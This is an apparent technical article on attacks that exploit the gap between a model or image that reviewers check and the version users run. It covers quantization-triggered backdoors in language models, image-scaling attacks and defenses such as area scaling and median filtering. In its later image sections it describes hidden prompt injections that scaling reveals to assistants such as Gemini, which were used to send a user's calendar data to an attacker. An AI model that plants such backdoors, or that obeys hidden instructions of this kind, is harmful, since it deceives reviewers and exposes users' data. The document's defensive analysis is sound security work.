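# Attacks that exploit the transformation between the model a reviewer checks and the model a user runs

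## How the version a reviewer checks can differ from the version a user runs

A machine-learning model often changes form between review and use. Software rounds the model's numbers to save memory, or repacks its files for another program. Software also changes the model's inputs before the model receives them, such as by shrinking a photograph to a fixed size or turning a sentence into a list of numbers. Each such step is a *transformation*, a fixed and repeatable procedure. The *reviewed version* is the form of a model or input that a person, scanner or test examines, and the *deployed version* is the form that runs or that the model receives.

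The deployed version usually differs from the reviewed one by a slight loss of quality. But security researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare an image or a model that looks harmless in the reviewed version and does something else in the deployed one. In several of these attacks, the transformation works as documented and the attacker doesn't break into any system. The attacks exploit the assumption that approval of one version carries over to the other.

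### One model on its way to a user

Qwen3.5-4B is a small language model from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Its *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by, which are set during training, and its *graph* is the list of operations and the order in which they run. Qwen says the model has 4 billion weights and publishes its scores on several dozen benchmarks, all for the original release.

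That release is on Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied two million models on the hub. Qwen uploaded 9.34 GB of files, nearly all of it in two weight files. These take up about two bytes per weight because the model is at *full precision*, meaning its weights are 16-bit or 32-bit numbers that nobody has compressed yet.

The remaining files are small, but the model does not work properly without them. A *tokenizer* cuts text into short pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary (here, 248,320 entries). A *chat template*, here a program under 8 kilobytes, turns a conversation into a single text for the model and marks who wrote each part. A configuration file describes the model's layers. These files and the weights together make up the *model artifact*.

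Suppose a company's security team wants to approve the model. The team downloads the release, scans the files for malicious code and runs its own tests. It does all this on the full-precision version, because that is the version the author published and the one the benchmark scores describe.

An employee with an 8 GB laptop cannot load 9 GB of weights, so the next step is *quantization*, which means rounding the weights to a small set of values. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that several popular methods share. The software splits the weights into blocks and takes the largest absolute value in each block as that block's scale. It divides each weight by the scale, which puts it between −1 and 1, and rounds the result to the nearest entry on a short fixed list. At 4 bits per weight, the list can have at most sixteen entries. To run the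 model, the software multiplies each weight's list entry by the block's scale to get an approximation of the original weight. For an older model of similar size, *Qwen3-4B-GGUF* offers a 16-bit file of 8.05 GB, an 8-bit file of 4.28 GB and a 4-bit file of 2.5 GB. LM Studio is an app that runs models locally, and its *Qwen3.5 4B* page lists 4 GB as the minimum memory for the Qwen model above.

Users can round a model themselves or download a version that someone else has rounded. The methods that Egashira and colleagues describe need so little computing power that users can apply them on their own machines, and popular software libraries include them. Other methods adjust the rounding using *calibration data*, ordinary inputs that serve to measure the model's internal values. These take more computing power, so one party typically runs them once and uploads the result. Hugging Face counts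 401 quantized versions of Qwen3.5-4B, according to the page for one of them, a 4-bit version by the user mahadev9. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found re-uploads for local use especially common among small, popular models. The hub has no single field that marks a model as quantized, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, identified quantized versions by searching names and tags for terms like "gguf" and "4bit".

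A company called Muniment made one of the 4-bit conversions. According to munimentai's *Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF*, the company first converted Qwen's files to GGUF at 16-bit precision. GGUF is a format that packs weights, metadata and chat template into a single file for local use. Muniment then quantized that file to 4 bits, which reduced it to 2.78 GB. It did no retraining, and it tells users that the model's behavior "follows the upstream model, subject to quantization loss".

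This is a fair description of what normally happens, but the loss can be considerable even when everyone is honest. In *Qwen3.5-4B-nvfp4*, mahadev9 compared a different 4-bit version with the original on about 100,000 tokens and found that the two agreed on the likeliest next token 78.61% of the time. That version also rounds the values passing between layers, so it is a harsher case than Muniment's. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) reports worse failures. Of 305 files tested from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, seven each solved at most six of 164 programming problems. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got identical weights every time, so the conversion had been faithful even though the resulting files did not work. None of the registries in that study documented a functional test of the files they offered.

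The last changes happen on the user's computer. The program that runs the model may *compile* the graph, translating it into instructions for the user's processor. It also applies the chat template and the tokenizer to whatever the user types. Two community files in Patodiya's study lacked a chat template, so the program used a generic one, and the models in those files solved 16 and 18 of the 164 problems. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101.

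### Many originals, one result

If *x* is the version a reviewer checks and *T* is the transformation applied to it before deployment, the user runs *T*(*x*). Rounding and shrinking both discard information, so many different originals produce the same *T*(*x*). The reviewer tests only one of those originals, and *T*(*x*) may behave like that one or like another.

For example, suppose a toy model adds up one hundred weights of 0.26 and answers "yes" if the total is above 28 and "no" otherwise. At full precision, the total is 26, so the model answers "no". Rounding every weight to the nearest 0.1 makes each one 0.3, which raises the total to 30 and changes the answer to "yes".

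No weight moved by more than 0.04, but the answer changed because all hundred moved in the same direction and the errors added up to 4. If the weights were scattered at random, rounding them to the nearest 0.1 would produce errors spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, which would mostly cancel. The sum of a hundred such independent errors has a standard deviation of about 0.29, and a shift of 4 is about fourteen times that. Good experience with quantizing ordinary models is therefore weak evidence about how quantization will affect a model whose weights someone arranged deliberately.

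A second toy model has weights of 0.34. Its total at full precision is 34, so it answers "yes", the opposite of the first model's answer. Its weights also round to 0.3, so the two models are identical after rounding. The same is true for any weights between 0.25 and 0.35, so the reviewer could see a total anywhere from 25 to 35 while the user would always get 30.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, give this structure a name and a proof. They fix a quantization method *Q* and a model *M*, and define the *Quantization Behavioral Equivalence Class* of *M* as the set of all full-precision models that *Q* turns into the same quantized model:

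E(*M*) = { *M*′ : *Q*(*M*′) = *Q*(*M*) }

For simple rounding, every weight has an interval of values that round to the same number, and the class consists of all ways of choosing one value from each interval. This makes the class a box with as many dimensions as the model has weights. The toy models share a box with a hundred dimensions, 0.1 wide in each. In real methods, the scale of a block depends on its largest weight, so the intervals for the other weights stay fixed only as long as that weight does. The word "behavioral" in the name is a little misleading, since membership depends on the weights alone and members can behave differently, as the next proposition states.

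Two models that round to the same quantized model can produce different outputs on some input of interest. The proof uses one input and a weight that can vary within its rounding interval and affects at least one of the model's output scores. Any non-degenerate network has such a weight. Changing only this weight within its interval changes the scores continuously, so two values of the weight must give different scores. Both values round to the same number, so the two quantized models are identical. If the model's top two answers were nearly tied, the change in scores can be enough to swap them.

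The proposition guarantees only that the two models differ on a single input, possibly by a minute amount. It leaves open whether a harmful quantized model has any harmless-looking original in its box. Egashira and colleagues state that nothing guarantees enough room for one, though they repeatedly found one in experiments. The proposition does show that even if the original passed and the file is its correct quantization, it does not follow that the file would pass. Showing that requires testing the file or supplying a further argument about this particular model.

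Attacks that exploit this difference are one kind of *backdoor* attack. A backdoor is unwanted behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that stays dormant until some condition holds. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) sorts backdoors by where the attacker plants them: in the training data, in the weights, or in the graph. The condition that activates a backdoor is usually a trigger in the input, such as a particular phrase or pattern of pixels. In a *quantization-conditioned backdoor*, the condition is the rounding done during quantization. The user need not type anything unusual, and a reviewer who tests only the full-precision model never creates the condition, however many inputs they try.

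### Honest and tampered transformations

An *honest transformation* works exactly as documented, so any attack must come through its input. Image scaling and quantization attacks both work this way. Egashira and colleagues consider an attacker who can study the quantization software but cannot alter it, so auditors would find nothing wrong with the software. This attacker also loses all control of the model once it is on the hub.

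If an attacker tampers with the transformation, the original model can be clean. Childress and colleagues list compilers and format converters among the places where an attacker can add hidden logic after training. A reviewer could inspect every weight of the original without learning anything about the attack, because it is added later.

Some attacks don't depend on a transformation. For example, an attacker can rewrite the chat template, a file in the same artifact as the weights. If the reviewer tests only the weights, the harmful template may reach the user unchanged.

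A check that reliably catches one kind of attack can be useless against another. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) analyzes this problem for GGUF files. It treats the deployed file as the output of a transformation whose inputs are the full-precision weights, the recipe that sets the precision of each part, the calibration data, the tokenizer and other non-weight parts, and the computing environment in which the conversion ran. The check it studies is to repeat the conversion from the same inputs and compare the results byte for byte. If a converter secretly edited the weights while quantizing them, the bytes will not match, and the mismatch proves tampering as long as an honest conversion has only one possible output. But if the model's author crafted the original weights to turn harmful when rounded, the repeat conversion reproduces the harmful file exactly, and the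 check passes. It also passes if a converter runs honest software on calibration data chosen to do damage. A match therefore rules out tampering during the conversion but does not show that the inputs are safe.

Behavioral tests on the deployed file can detect an attack introduced at any stage, but only if they happen to trigger the malicious behavior.

Both kinds of check, like the attack itself, depend on the transformation being deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. An attacker without access to the user's computer can run the public quantization software and see what the user will get. A reviewer can do the same and examine *T*(*x*) before any user does. But both have to know which *T* to run. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who must guess the user's method and can only aim at common defaults, from an insider, who knows it in advance. Similarly,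 a reviewer who vets a model for the general public faces hundreds of conversions, while one who works for an organization that has settled on a single format has one file to test.

A conversion that is deterministic on one setup can also give different output on another. Liu and Tsai ran 16 combinations of machine, software build and file format ten times each, and each combination gave the same bytes every time. But with default settings, three of the four formats came out different on two types of processor, because of a compiler setting that affects how the processor rounds intermediate results. Similarly, Muniment could reproduce its Qwen conversion exactly only after fixing the versions of all the supporting software.

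These differences are small. In the 4-bit format that Liu and Tsai measured, changing the processor altered 0.22% of the weights, most of them very slightly. A behavioral test would probably give the same result, and an attack whose effect is spread over many weights would probably survive. But a single changed byte makes a byte comparison fail, and a reviewer who does not know how the converter built its software cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether a compiler or an attacker caused it.

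## How shrinking an image can change what it shows

Image scaling is the transformation whose misuse researchers understand best. Resizing software computes each pixel of the small image from a few pixels of the large one, so anyone who knows the formula can work out which pixels of the large image affect the result. In the notation above, *x* is the image a person looks at, *T* is the resizing step and *T*(*x*) is the smaller image the model receives.

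Resizing became routine because many image classifiers accept only one input size. VGG19, a standard image-recognition network, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and another, Inception V3, takes 299 × 299. Photographs are usually larger, so software shrinks them before passing them to the network.

### The sampling grid and the kernel

Common imaging libraries shrink an image in one direction and then in the other, so a single row of pixels is enough to explain the process. If the software shrinks a row of *n* pixels to *n*′ pixels, the *scaling ratio* is β = *n*/*n*′. For example, shrinking 896 pixels to 224 gives β = 4.

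For each output pixel *p*, the software marks a point in the original row. The points lie β pixels apart, at positions *g*(*p*) = *p*β, and over a whole image they form a regular grid. The simplest algorithm, nearest-neighbor scaling, copies whichever pixel is closest to each point. Other algorithms take a weighted average of the pixels around the point. The function that sets the weights is the *kernel*, *w*, and if *s*(*u*) is the value of the source pixel at position *u*, the output pixel is

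*d*(*p*) = Σ *w*(*g*(*p*) − *u*) · *s*(*u*), summed over all *u*.

In practice the sum has few terms, because the kernel gives zero weight to pixels outside a small window. The *kernel width* σ is the length of the window's side in source pixels. It is 1 for nearest-neighbor scaling. It is normally 2 for bilinear scaling, whose weights fall off in a straight line from the center, and 4 for bicubic scaling, whose weights follow a smooth curve.

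In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues draw a row of nine pixels that a bilinear kernel reduces to two. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth source pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six source pixels could have any color without changing the output. This happens whenever the kernel is narrower than the step between grid points, because its windows then leave gaps.

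### Aliasing

Gaps do little harm to an ordinary photograph, where neighboring pixels tend to be similar, but they matter when the image changes quickly from one pixel to the next. For example, a row in which every fourth pixel is white and the rest are black looks dark gray from a distance. Nearest-neighbor scaling with β = 4 also picks every fourth pixel, so the shrunken row comes out entirely white or entirely black, depending on where the grid starts.

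Engineers call this *aliasing*, the same effect that makes finely striped shirts shimmer on television. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, avoiding it requires a sampling rate *f*<sub>T</sub> of at least twice the highest frequency in the signal, or *f*<sub>T</sub> ≥ 2*f*<sub>max</sub>. The row above repeats every four pixels, so it contains a frequency of at least a quarter of a cycle per pixel. It therefore needs at least one sample every two pixels, but the scaling software takes only one every four.

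Below the required rate, the samples fit several different signals, so the original cannot be determined from them alone. A well-designed scaling algorithm therefore smooths the image before sampling it, which removes the fast changes that the small image could not represent. A wide kernel does this well, but a kernel of fixed width becomes less effective as the ratio grows, because the grid points move apart while the kernel stays the same size.

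Aliasing is normally accidental, but Quiring and colleagues describe the image-scaling attack as deliberate aliasing, in which the attacker sets the pixels on the grid to form a chosen picture.

### From a sheep to a wolf

The idea first appeared in a preprint, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017), which presented a 672 × 224 pixel picture of sheep. When Caffe, a software framework for neural networks, shrank the picture to the 224 × 224 pixels that the classifier required, the result showed a wolf, and the classifier labelled it "White Wolf".

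The classifier correctly labeled the image it received. In the better-known *adversarial examples*, by contrast, small changes to an image cause a particular network to misclassify it. An image-scaling attack works on any model whose inputs pass through the same scaling step, and making the model more robust does not help. The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the output size, but not the model's weights or training data.

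The preprint explained the effect with nearest-neighbor scaling from 4 × 4 pixels to 2 × 2, where four of the sixteen pixels determine the result and the other twelve can have any value. It also suggested that bicubic scaling would be safer, but later work showed this was only partly true.

Two years later, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the attack and tested it more widely. It succeeded against the default scaling algorithms of three major frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and against their bicubic options. Those tests used a single pair of images, a sheep and a wolf, so they show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it works.

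Xiao and colleagues ran a larger test on commercial services. They collected 935 photographs in 17 categories, none showing sheep or similar animals, and altered each so that it would shrink to the same picture of a sheep. They submitted the altered images to image-recognition services from Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba's Aliyun and Microsoft Azure, none of which disclosed how it resized images. For every image, the highest-confidence label from each of the three Chinese services was a sheep or a goat. Azure's results were more mixed, but it tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun confirmed the problem and began working on fixes, and Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

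The same work lists conditions under which the attack fails. If the large image is only slightly larger than the small one, there are too few spare pixels to hide anything. A black picture hidden in a white one leaves visible dark dots. Cropping or blurring an image before scaling can also make the attack fail, although an attacker who knows about these steps may be able to allow for them.

### How many pixels matter

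By 2019 it was clear that one kind of attack worked against several algorithms in several libraries, but not why. Quiring and colleagues found the common cause in the relation between β and σ. Each output pixel depends on at most σ² source pixels, since the window covers σ pixels in each direction. The source image has β² pixels for every output pixel. When the ratio and the width are the same on both sides, the share *r* of source pixels that can affect the output therefore satisfies

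*r* ≤ σ²/β².

Shrinking an 896 × 896 image to 224 × 224 reduces it from 802,816 pixels to 50,176. With nearest-neighbor scaling, each output pixel uses one source pixel, so the output depends on 1/16 of the source pixels. A bilinear kernel with a fixed width of 2 uses at most four source pixels for each output pixel, or 1/4 of the total. A bicubic kernel with a fixed width of 4 can use sixteen, which is all of them.

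The attacker usually chooses the source image's size, and so controls β. The table gives the largest share of source pixels that can affect a 224 × 224 output.

| Source image | β | Nearest-neighbor (σ = 1) | Fixed bilinear (σ = 2) | Fixed bicubic (σ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 × 448 | 2 | 1/4 | all | all |
| 896 × 896 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | all |
| 1792 × 1792 | 8 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

This explains the early belief that bicubic scaling was safe. It is considerably better than the alternatives at moderate ratios, but its advantage disappears once β exceeds 4. The formula also counts every pixel in the window equally, but the bicubic kernel gives very little weight to pixels near the edge, so fewer pixels matter in practice than the bound suggests.

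OpenCV and TensorFlow, two of the three libraries that Quiring and colleagues examined, used fixed kernel widths for all three algorithms in the table. The third, Pillow, widens its kernel as the ratio grows, to 2β for bilinear scaling and 4β for bicubic. Putting σ = 2β into the formula gives a bound of 4 at every ratio. Since a share cannot exceed 1, a bound above 1 means that the windows overlap and a source pixel can contribute to several output pixels. Enlarging the source image then creates no unused pixels, and any pixel the attacker changes to control one part of the output also disturbs the parts next to it. Pillow's nearest-neighbor option still copies one pixel per grid point, so it lacks this protection.

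Image scaling and model quantization can both turn many different originals into the same result, but they constrain those originals differently. With simple rounding, an attacker can change every weight without changing the result, but only within a narrow interval. With nearest-neighbor scaling at β = 4, 1/16 of the pixels must stay fixed, and the attacker can set the rest to any value. The large image can therefore show something unrelated to the small one, provided that the fixed pixels are sparse enough to escape notice.

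### What people noticed

In an image-scaling attack, the small image must show what the attacker wants, and the large image must still look like the harmless original. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. For example, an attacker could paste the wolf over the whole sheep picture, and it would shrink to a wolf, but a reviewer would see the wolf in the large image and reject it.

Quiring and colleagues measured the two conditions separately. They took 600 source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and paired each with a randomly chosen target image of a different class. The pairs covered scaling ratios from 2 to 10, with 120 pairs in each of five ranges.

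To check the small image, the researchers gave it to VGG19 and compared its five most likely labels with those for the target. The attack passed this fairly lenient test in almost every case. The exception was Pillow's bilinear scaling, where the success rate was 87%. On this measure alone, the choice of library hardly seems to matter.

The large images gave a very different result. Quiring and colleagues showed them to 36 people, three for each range of ratios, and asked whether they could see the source, the hidden target or an unrelated class, allowing more than one answer. An attack succeeded if the participant named only the source. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attack images went unnoticed at ratios above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, participants identified the hidden target every time.

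These results follow the formula closely. The attacker can leave most of the large image unchanged if only a few of its pixels affect the small one. If all of them do, the attacker can still produce the planned small image, but must change so much of the large one that the target becomes visible in it.

The study measured whether people could recognize the hidden object, not whether they noticed that the image looked odd. Someone who saw a sheep covered in faint specks would have answered "sheep", and the attack would have counted as a success. A reviewer looking for tampering might do better than these participants, and one skimming thousands of training images would probably do worse.

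Quiring and colleagues also compared the original and altered images using the *peak signal-to-noise ratio*, a standard measure of similarity in decibels. They treated values above 25 as a strong match and values below 15 as a failed attack. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, similarity rose with the scaling ratio and passed 25 decibels, the same trend as in the study with people.

### From wrong labels to hidden instructions

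Newer AI assistants accept images of many sizes, but the services that run them still shrink large ones. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, a screenshot of 3840 × 2160 pixels becomes 2576 × 1449 on models from Claude 4.7 onward (a ratio of about 1.5) and 1456 × 819 on older ones (about 2.6). Larger uploads give larger ratios, up to a limit of 8,000 pixels per side. OpenAI also resizes images, by rules that depend on the model and the level of detail, and Google's *Media resolution* describes settings that cap how much image data its Gemini models process.

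A user may not be able to tell when an image has been shrunk. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned page of 1075 × 1520 pixels. Both sides are within the older models' limit of 1,568 pixels, but the page exceeds a separate limit on total size, so the service shrinks it to 924 × 1307. The service shrinks oversized images unless the developer asks for an error message instead.

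A hidden image can at worst make a classifier produce a wrong label. An assistant also reads text in images, and it may follow instructions it finds there as though they came from the user. This is a form of *prompt injection*, the security term for an attack that places instructions in material a model processes. If the assistant can send email or open files, the attack can do much more harm than a wrong answer would.

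*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, showed that image scaling could deliver such instructions. The researchers demonstrated this on Google's Gemini (through its command-line tool, web interface and programming interface), Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an assistant from another company. In each case the user saw an ordinary picture, while the model received a smaller version containing readable text.

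In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking image to the Gemini command-line tool. Scaling the image down revealed text that led the assistant to send the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool showed no preview, so the user could not see the scaled-down image that the model received. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large image instead, which may be worse than displaying nothing because it gives the user a reason to believe they have checked the input.

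The theft also depended on how the researchers had connected Gemini to Zapier, a service that links applications. They used a default configuration that approved every action without asking the user. With a confirmation step, the hidden text would still have reached the model, but the user could have refused to send the data. Trail of Bits reported working demonstrations without success rates, so its disclosure shows that these products were vulnerable but not how reliably an attacker could have exploited them.

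### Attempts to measure the effect on newer models

Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report a success rate in *Chameleon*, but it is weak evidence. They tested an automated attack on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 images. Two versions of the attack succeeded in 87 and 91 of 100 trials, while the paper's abstract gives a rate of 84.5%.

It is also unclear how much of this success came from scaling. Zeeshan and Satti report a rate between 86% and 92% for every scaling algorithm they tried, and take this as a sign that the attack is general. But the root-cause analysis predicts large differences between algorithms. One would expect similar rates if the changes to the image confused the model by themselves, with scaling playing little part. Zeeshan and Satti also claim that the changes are invisible, but they did not test this on people. The average distances they report between original and altered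 images correspond to roughly 21 and 23 decibels, below the 25 that Quiring and colleagues treated as a strong match.

In November 2026, Zhao, Ji and colleagues reported a more careful experiment in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They combined 30 hidden texts with 10 types of scene to make 300 test images of 512 × 512 pixels, which they finalized before querying any of the models under test. Each model received every image twice, once at full size and once shrunk to 64 × 64, with a request to describe the image and any text in it. A separate language model, which never saw the images, judged whether each description contained the hidden text. An attack counted as successful only if the model missed the text at full size and found it in the small version.

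The average success rate across four commercial models was 58.75%. It ranged from 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o in between. An existing image generator not adapted to this task reached 41.08%.

The effect shrank quickly at less extreme ratios. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with the same images at three other sizes:

| Size after shrinking | β | Average success rate |
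|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues describe 64 × 64 as a stress test and do not claim that commercial services shrink images that far. Anthropic's published sizes suggest that its service does not, since it leaves even a 1000 × 1000 image at full size. A 512-pixel image would reach Claude at 64 pixels only if other software, such as a thumbnail generator, shrank it first.

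The experiment also defines a hidden text as one that the model fails to report at full size. A person might still notice such a text, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim otherwise. So the 58.75% is not comparable with the 2020 results, where human participants judged the large images.

AI agents also notice hidden instructions more often than they obey them. Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages and had two agents navigate them. Gemini 3 Flash noticed a hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, against 37.33% for the baseline, and GPT-4o in 30.33%, against 12.67%. But out of 300 cases, Gemini took a relevant harmful action in only 12 (4.00%), against 7 (2.33%) for the baseline, and GPT-4o in 11 (3.67%), against 5 (1.67%). These differences in harmful actions are small enough to be due to chance.

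The most important result for defenders may be that the attack does not seem to rely on a few well-placed pixels. In a separate test on 100 images, Zhao and colleagues applied area resampling, which should disrupt an attack of that kind because it averages all the pixels in each block instead of skipping some. The success rate fell only from 68% to 67%.

The likely reason is that these images do not depend on aliasing. The hidden text consists of large, coarse shapes inside a busy texture, such as foliage or woven fabric, which obscures the letters at full size. Shrinking the image averages the texture away and leaves the coarse shapes, much as some optical illusions show one picture up close and another from across the room. In an aliasing attack, the scaling software creates a picture from samples that misrepresent the large image, whereas here it correctly preserves the large image's coarse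 content, which includes the text.

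## How image-scaling attacks are prevented and detected

Most published defenses target attacks that depend on aliasing, where a sparse set of pixels in the large image determines what the small one looks like. The operator of an image classifier can resize images using every pixel, repair the pixels that control the small image before resizing, or reject images that show signs of tampering. In later sections, we look for counterparts of all three defenses for model weights.

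The first two approaches either keep the hidden picture out of the small image or make it visible in the large one.

### Resizing with every pixel

The previous section showed that source pixels go unused when the kernel width σ is smaller than the scaling ratio β. Quiring and colleagues derive two requirements for a robust algorithm from this. The kernel must widen with the ratio, so that σ ≥ β and every source pixel falls inside at least one window. It must also weight all pixels in the window equally, because a pixel with almost no weight is nearly as useful to an attacker as one the algorithm skips.

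*Area scaling* meets both requirements. It divides the large image into blocks of β × β pixels and averages each block. At β = 4, every output pixel is the mean of 16 source pixels, so changing one of them from black to white moves the output by only 1/16 of the brightness range. In nearest-neighbor scaling, a single source pixel can determine the output pixel completely. OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow all offered area scaling in the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, but the major machine-learning frameworks used bilinear scaling by default.

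With area scaling, the altered large image must differ from the original, in mean squared error, by at least as much as the attacker's small image differs from the one the original would produce. To shift the average of a block by *d*, the changes to its pixels must average *d*, so their mean square is at least *d*². This holds for every block, however large the source image is. With nearest-neighbor scaling, the attacker changes only one pixel in β², so the error in the large image is 1/β² of the error in the small one. At β = 4 that is a sixteenth, which raises the peak signal-to-noise ratio by 12 decibels.

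Pillow's bilinear and bicubic options widen the kernel but do not weight pixels equally, so their protection depends on overlapping windows. The attack in the user study always left the hidden target visible with these two options, but it was not designed for Pillow. Quiring and colleagues therefore also tested an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows the defense and adjusts to it. They limited how much the attack could alter the large image, to keep the target from showing, and ran it on 120 image pairs with ratios between 4 and 5. The attack never produced the planned small image with bilinear scaling. With bicubic scaling it did so once (0.83%), but the target was plainly visible in the attack image.

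Researchers wrote two new attacks against area scaling, because the existing attack works on rows and columns while area scaling works on blocks. One spread the change evenly over each block, and the other concentrated it in as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target image after scaling, but the target was also visible in every large image. The large images' average similarity to the originals was 8.6 decibels for the first attack and 6.7 for the second. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, 8.6 decibels means a typical error of about 95, compared with about 14 for a strong match of 25 decibels. The concentrated attack had to change around half the pixels in most images, and 28% in the most favorable ones.

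The researchers then made the attack easier by choosing, for each target, the source image that most resembled it after shrinking. For the 100 best pairs, similarity rose to 16 and 12 decibels. The higher figure is just above the study's 15-decibel cut-off for a failed attack, so whether those attacks failed depends on the researchers' inspection, which found the target visible in all cases.

Mean squared error is only a rough guide to what people notice, and area resampling leaves the coarse hidden text of Zhao and colleagues almost intact.

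### What robust resizing costs

Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, measured the effect on accuracy. Lohn resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 2000 × 2000 pixels and hid another of the 1,000 inside each at 299 × 299, the input size of the Inception V3 classifier. Lohn then downscaled the images with TensorFlow's resizing function, once with default settings and once with *antialiasing*, an option that makes each output pixel depend on a much wider area of the source. The table gives the share of images for which Inception's top prediction was correct.

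| Images and resizing | Label of the large image | Label of the hidden image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, default | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Attacked, default | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Clean, antialiased | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| Attacked, antialiased | 82.1% | 0.3% |

With default settings, the classifier recognized the hidden photographs about as well as it normally recognizes clean ones. Antialiasing reduced this to chance, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points, which Lohn attributes to blurring. Accuracy on attacked images was another three points lower because the planted pixels still contribute a little to the average. Quiring and colleagues saw the same effect with area scaling and Pillow. The remaining traces no longer produced the attacker's label, but they sometimes kept the classifier from finding the right one. Lohn did not test an adaptive attacker.

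A second classifier, VGG16, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the hidden photographs did not appear intact in its input. Its accuracy on the large images still fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, because the resized images contained scattered pixels from the hidden ones. An attack prepared for one system can thus reduce the accuracy of another. Antialiasing restored accuracy to 67.7%.

Robust resizing is also slower, by orders of magnitude for large images according to Lohn, though the extra time may not matter in a system that runs a large neural network on every image. Adding robust resizing to an existing system can be awkward. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) point out in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* that a model trained on images resized with one algorithm may lose accuracy with another, and that changing the algorithm can mean changing software libraries or retraining the model.

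Many developers use their library's default scaling algorithm. In 2020, Lohn found that TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable with default settings, while scikit-image, another library, applied antialiasing by default. PyTorch's standard image tools used Pillow and were less exposed, but a faster replacement built on OpenCV reintroduced the weakness.

Quiring and colleagues found that at certain scaling ratios, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow behave exactly like nearest-neighbor scaling. This happens because the sampling points fall exactly on source pixels, and the fixed-width kernels give every neighboring pixel a weight of zero. A developer who switched from nearest-neighbor to bicubic for safety would gain nothing at those ratios. Pillow's widened kernels do not have this problem.

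### Repairing the pixels that matter

For systems that have to keep a vulnerable algorithm, Quiring and colleagues proposed cleaning the image before resizing it. The defender knows the algorithm and the output size just as the attacker does, and so can work out which source pixels will control the result. Simply deleting those pixels would stop the attack but also ruin the small image. The defense instead rebuilds them from their surroundings:

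1. List every source pixel that the scaling step will use.
2. Around each one, mark a window of 2β × 2β pixels.
3. Leave out all listed pixels in the window, since the attacker may have changed them too.
4. Replace the central pixel with the median of the remaining ones.

The usual algorithm then shrinks the repaired image. This method is called the *selective median filter*. With nearest-neighbor scaling at β = 4, each window holds 64 pixels, four of which are on the list, so each listed pixel is replaced with the median of the other 60. The *selective random filter* copies one of the remaining pixels at random instead of taking the median, which is faster.

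Both filters depend on the attacker leaving most of the large image unchanged. This is a fair assumption for a successful attack, because the large image must still look like the original. The median adds some protection if the attacker alters the surrounding pixels, since it ignores a minority of extreme values. An attacker has to change about half the window on average to move the median to a chosen value.

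Quiring and colleagues applied the filters to all the attack images that had worked in their earlier tests, and none still produced the target's label. The filters also restored the classifier's original answer, which robust resizing could not do reliably. The ranges below cover seven combinations of library and algorithm.

| | Median filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images with the original prediction restored | 99.6–100% | 88.1–97.7% |
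| Clean images with the prediction unchanged | 98.9–99.6% | 89.1–98.0% |

The random filter did worst with nearest-neighbor scaling, where it changed the prediction for roughly one clean image in ten. However, it is faster than the median filter, because its running time depends only on the number of pixels to repair, while the median filter's grows with the square of the scaling ratio. Both filters were much slower than plain nearest-neighbor scaling, but almost ten times faster than running the VGG19 classifier on the resulting image.

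The adaptive attacks on the filters changed the controlling pixels and those around them. Quiring and colleagues proved that their attack on the median filter makes the fewest possible changes when windows do not overlap. This attack succeeded only when allowed to change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and beating the random filter required changing more. Changing even 20% left clear traces. People shown the images that beat the median filter spotted the hidden target in the vast majority of them, and the remaining images were badly distorted.

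The repair works well because the defender knows exactly which pixels to distrust. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) describes a related attack on a camera's raw sensor data, before the camera converts it to an ordinary picture. Average and median filters applied to all the data reduced the attack's success rate to zero. But the filters' windows mixed altered and unaltered points, so they did not reliably recover the picture the camera should have produced.

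### The claim to stop every variant

Quiring and colleagues claim that their reconstruction defense "prevents all possible attack variants". Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz later tested a kind of attack that the earlier study had not considered, using the scaling step to hide an ordinary adversarial example rather than an unrelated picture.

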